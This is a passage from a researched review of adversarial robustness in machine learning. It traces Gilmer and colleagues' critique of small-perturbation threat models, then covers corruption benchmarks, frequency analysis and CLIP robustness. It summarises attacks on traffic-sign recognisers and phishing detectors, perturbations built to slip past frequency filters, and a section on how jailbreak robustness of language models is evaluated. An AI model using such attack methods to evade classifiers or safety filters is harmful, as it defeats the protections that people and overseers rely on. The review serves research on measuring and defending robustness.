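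This is a good counterexample to the claim that no real attacker starts from a fixed picture. It is weaker evidence that an attacker's changes must be invisible, since an ad network might accept a faint pattern that readers don't mind. The researchers also devised the attacks themselves. In practice, websites such as Facebook were evading ad blockers by disguising the code of their pages, although this stops working once a blocker looks only at the finished page.

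Attacks using altered traffic signs also turned out to be feasible. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a broader test, reports attacks that always worked against certain functions of some commercial systems, but much lower success overall than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. Neither result addresses Gilmer and colleagues' main point about stop signs, that an attacker would choose an easier method.

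In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at which methods attackers choose. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples in the narrow sense. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

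Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend threat models that account for the resources an attacker uses, including human effort, and cover the whole system around the classifier. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and an attacker has to get through all of them.

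This supports Gilmer's view of real attackers, with some reservations. Victims may never notice or report a successful attack, and the phishing sample left out any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Little had changed by May 2026, when *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cited their work in stating that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network's defences.

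### Measuring changes without lp norms

Gilmer and colleagues had also asked for better measures of which changes preserve a picture's content. They expected this to be difficult because the best measures of similarity relied on neural networks, which were themselves being tested. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note that attackers can fool these learned measures, and propose one that needs no trained network.

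Their measure depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. For a picture x, a direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the point where that happens. The threat of a change δ is then

max over unsafe u of [ (length of δ along u) / g(x, u) ]

with negative lengths counted as zero. A change that goes straight to the point where the label changes scores 1. Random noise can be much longer and still score low, because little of it points in any one unsafe direction. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training pictures of other classes. On ImageNet, noise, blur and compression with a large lp size scored low, while changes that altered the true label scored high.

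This comes closer to content preservation than an lp limit does, but a defender still can't use it to work out which of the permitted changes an attacker would bother to make.

### The same argument about language models

Research on attacks moved to large language models, where attackers can write almost anything. The shift has brought the research closer to the realism Gilmer and colleagues wanted, but it has made results harder to check. In February 2025, two groups independently warned that the field might repeat its earlier failures.

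Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, object that tests confuse what a model ought to refuse with whether it keeps refusing under attack. Some benchmarks, for instance, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Many tests also use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a new version of that judge can change the results. Schwinn and colleagues suggest narrower tests, such as whether a model uses slurs, which are easy to detect. They also suggest more work on open models that other researchers can examine.

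Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. With image classifiers, success meant a wrong label, and ε limited how much the attacker could change the input. With language models, people disagree about what counts as harmful, there is no natural limit on the input, and companies update their models without notice. They cite the rules paper for the view that withstanding small lp perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. It is necessary in the worst case, because an attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones. But it doesn't follow that a defender should accept more errors on ordinary inputs to gain this robustness.

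The two groups mostly agree. Schwinn and colleagues describe the other paper as reinforcing their own, and Rando and colleagues also recommend smaller, well-defined problems for scientific work. Schwinn and colleagues disagree with a view that Rando and colleagues set out, that the field has finally begun to tackle real security and should expect it to be difficult. They concede that simpler tests could widen the gap between research and real threats. Companies surround their models with filters and monitoring that such tests leave out, and image classifiers that withstood lp attacks failed on simple colour changes.

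For Rando and colleagues, the choice depends on the purpose of the study. If researchers want to expose a danger in a real system, a demonstration can be valuable even when nobody can define "harmful" precisely. If they want to understand why models fail, they need a problem narrow enough to measure progress on, as lp perturbations once were. Rando and colleagues say researchers should state which purpose a paper serves, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked of work on images.

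## Robustness as performance under distribution shift

Gilmer's alternative to the standard rules was to test models on inputs that differ from their training data in ordinary ways. In his Stanford talk, he gave the example of a medical model trained on high-quality images taken in controlled settings and then used with a phone camera. Such a model may fail often even though nobody is attacking it.

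### Counting errors and finding the nearest one

The training data come from a distribution p, and the model is used on inputs from a distribution q. In the noise paper, q consists of randomly altered pictures from p. Ford and colleagues define corruption robustness as P[x is not in E] for x drawn from q, where E is the set of inputs the model gets wrong, so it falls as the model gets more of q wrong. Adversarial robustness uses pictures drawn from p and depends only on whether each has an error within ε, not on how many there are.

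A defence can therefore move the nearest error farther away without shrinking the rest of the error set. In his talk, Gilmer called defending against the nearest error "not a useful measure of robustness".

Ford and colleagues had already looked at whether nearby errors differ from other errors in anything besides distance. They drew two-dimensional slices through the space of possible pictures, each passing through a clean picture, an error found by adding random noise, and an error found with an attack. In the slices they highlight, both errors lay in one connected region. Another slice joined an adversarial picture to an ordinary test picture that the model had misclassified as an elephant. Some slices were less tidy, so this is an illustration and not a general result.

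They also had a practical reason to prefer corruption robustness. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, but to measure corruption robustness, a researcher only has to alter some pictures and count the mistakes.

### What the first corruption tests found

Ford and colleagues used ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two benchmarks by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. Both apply 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary test pictures, each at five levels of severity.

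Adding random noise to the training pictures raised an ImageNet model's average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 45.0% to 52.6%. About two thirds of that gain came from two kinds of noise similar to the training noise. But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on reduced contrast.

Adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 80.9%, but accuracy on the most severe contrast change fell from 85.7% to 55.3%, and on the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. A model trained on mild random noise was only 19.4% accurate on severe contrast change. These losses would not have shown up in a test that used only small perturbations.

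Training on noisy images didn't even make models reliable on new noisy images. One CIFAR-10 model reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy versions of its training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy versions of new ones.

The benchmark was sensitive to small details in how the images were prepared. An ImageNet model was 57% accurate on severe noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which used compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets. The gap shows how fragile the model was, and it also means that corruption scores are comparable only when researchers prepare the images in the same way.

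Noise also provided a simple check on defences. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had discredited, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy in random noise. The defences' inventors could have run this test without designing a better attack. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small changes but still did worse in noise than an ordinary network.

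### Why helping with noise can hurt with fog

Gilmer's explanation was that models rely on superficial correlations, patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data. In his talk, he imagined a classifier for apples and oranges that only checks whether a photo has more red pixels than orange ones. It could score 100% on test photos from the same source as its training data but would call a green apple an orange.

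Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by splitting pictures into frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Models trained and tested on ImageNet pictures that contained almost nothing but low frequencies were over 30% accurate, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Models given only very high frequencies were over 50% accurate, using detail that people can barely see.

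This suggests why training on noise has mixed results. Random noise has much more of its strength at high frequencies than natural images do, so a model trained on it learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns. The model then does worse on fog and contrast changes, which mostly alter those broad patterns.

To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed l2 size at chosen frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model made less than half as many errors as models trained on noise or on adversarial examples. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary model did far worse than the other two.

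Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations that its designers had tuned only for accuracy on clean images. They left out its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes both. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Training | Clean pictures | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
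|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 77 | 68 | 57 | 90 | 82 |
| Random noise | 94 | 83 | 92 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 81 | 83 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 86 | 78 | 76 | 95 | 95 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by four points but did worse than the ordinary model on the benchmark's own score. That score divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error before averaging, which penalizes failures on corruptions that the ordinary model handles well. The ordinary model scores 100, and lower is better. Adversarial training scored 108 and AutoAugment 64.

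Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues created noise with the same frequency profile as fog and trained a model on it. Accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because natural images carry most of their information there. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo later found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its data, training method and design.

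In the Fourier study, Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial perturbations against an ordinary model were spread over all frequencies, and that those against an adversarially trained model were mostly low-frequency. Some researchers had assumed that perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies and had tried to remove them by compressing the picture, but an attacker facing a filter like this can search among the frequencies it lets through. Adding a single wave pattern, strong enough to be plainly visible, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% while leaving the objects recognizable. An attacker could use such a pattern without knowing anything about the model.

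### The exchange with Ilyas and colleagues

In a 2019 Distill comment, Gilmer and Hendrycks replied to Ilyas and colleagues, who had attributed adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people don't notice. Gilmer and Hendrycks called this a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. In their view, a model that relies on superficial patterns fails whenever those patterns change, and an attacker picks the worst change. They wanted researchers to build harder and more varied tests instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

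As evidence, they wrote that adversarial training had cut accuracy on fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, but the tables in the noise paper give those figures for severe contrast change. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since accuracy on severe fog fell by a similar amount.

Ilyas and colleagues agreed that lp perturbations are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand. But they wanted to show that models and people rely on different patterns, and a tiny change that no person notices is good evidence of this. They welcomed the high-frequency results as another example of that difference. They also said that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove, so the connection was less widely accepted than Gilmer and Hendrycks implied.

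The two sides largely agreed about why models fail but disagreed about the purpose of the small perturbations. Gilmer objected that lp robustness is weak evidence of real-world reliability, but that is not a reason to avoid using small perturbations to compare models with people.

### Average cases and worst cases

A model can do well on average and still fail in the worst case. In the earlier flat-boundary example, a 1% error rate in noise put the nearest error at distance 0.23. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would increase that distance only to 0.48, still less than a tenth of the length of the noise. At that rate, a test with 10,000 pictures would probably show no errors, but an attacker could still find one.

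Gilmer and his co-authors described lower error on noisy pictures as a necessary step towards security against attackers who may change anything except a picture's content, but they did not claim that good average performance is enough. Ford and colleagues likewise wrote that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust on average. Both statements leave open how much worst-case robustness a large but incomplete improvement in average performance would bring.

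Worst-case robustness guarantees something about average performance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey, treats adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. If no change smaller than ε fools a model on some picture, no random change smaller than ε does either. The guarantee is weak in practice because most corruptions are far larger than the perturbations a defence covers.

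Results on MNIST show that adversarial robustness may carry over little to other corruptions. Norman Mu and Gilmer released *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted digits, and reported that it exposed failures that measures of adversarial robustness can't detect. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) compared several models on it. Adversarial training severely reduced performance on some corruptions and didn't significantly improve it overall, whereas training on random noise did significantly better than ordinary training.

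### Progress on corruptions and other shifts

In his next papers, Gilmer looked for training methods that help with corruptions absent from the training data. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, including Gilmer, 2019) describes a way to make training pictures more varied while keeping them realistic. The method passes a picture through several short chains of random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, then blends the results with the original. An extra term in the loss penalizes the model when its predictions differ across the original and two such blends. The team left out every operation that resembled a corruption in the benchmark.

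Averaged over four network designs, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. AugMix, which varies the training images, therefore helped far more against ordinary corruptions than adversarial training, which defends against the nearest error.

Corruptions are only one kind of shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which Gilmer also co-wrote, collected examples of naturally occurring shifts. Its ImageNet-R dataset contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary network had an error rate of 7.9% on photographs of these classes and 63.9% on the depictions. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, another method of varying the training pictures, reduced the error rate on the depictions to 53.2%.

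Adversarial training raised it to 68.6% and raised the error rate on ordinary photographs to 25.1%. The gap between the two was the smallest of all the methods compared, but a small gap can simply mean that a model is worse on both.

Every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, which answered critics who doubted that artificial tests predict performance on real images. But the same methods helped little when the pictures came from a different country. A network trained to recognize types of shop in North American street pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures from North America and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best method tested only reduced the error rate in France to 55.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they evaluated helped consistently and that researchers should test several shifts at once.

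A model can improve under one distribution shift and not under another, which complicates Gilmer's proposal. He had objected to the field's reliance on one score, and "robustness to distribution shift" can't replace it as a single measure.

### Models trained on the web

Larger training sets have since changed what counts as a shift. An early sign of this appears in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where training first on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a large network's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, so the network had probably already seen pictures like those in ImageNet-R. Training on a set of ImageNet pictures ten times the usual size hardly helped a smaller network.

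By 2025 the same problem affected ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures used to train vision models, contains noisy, blurred and foggy pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Recent models score well on ImageNet-C, but its corruptions are no longer new to them.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, though people still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on similar tests. So the gains under shift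 are partly real, even if some of the improvement on older benchmarks came from familiarity.

Better performance on distribution shift benchmarks has not brought adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web pictures, which does much better on the older shift benchmarks than models trained only on ImageNet. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on 16 collections of pictures without training it on any of them. Its accuracy was 69.8% on unaltered pictures, but fell to 1.6% when an attacker could change each pixel by one brightness step out of 255, and to 0.0% with four steps. These figures are more reliable than most figures for defences, because a successful attack proves that the error exists.

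This result supports Gilmer's view that a nearby error is weak evidence of how a model will perform under ordinary shifts. But it counts against the noise paper's stronger suggestion that the two research communities were working on essentially the same problem, since engineers made large gains on one community's problem and almost none on the other's.

Adversarial robustness still requires work aimed directly at it, and that work still lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with versions that other researchers had trained further on adversarial examples. The most robust version, FARE, kept 52.8% accuracy under a strong attack with four brightness steps, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 56.2%, nearly 14 points below the original CLIP's. Its first layer had become biased toward low frequencies, the same bias that Yin and colleagues had found in 2019.

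Nie and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation and works without changing CLIP's parameters. It smooths away high frequencies in each picture and replaces most of the output of an early processing step with a fixed pattern, which they fitted using 2,000 pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67.0%. With perturbations of four brightness steps, accuracy was 57.2% under one standard attack and 53.5% under another, so accuracy against the strongest possible attack of that size is at most 53.5%. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could design perturbations to pass through the filter, which could reduce accuracy much further.
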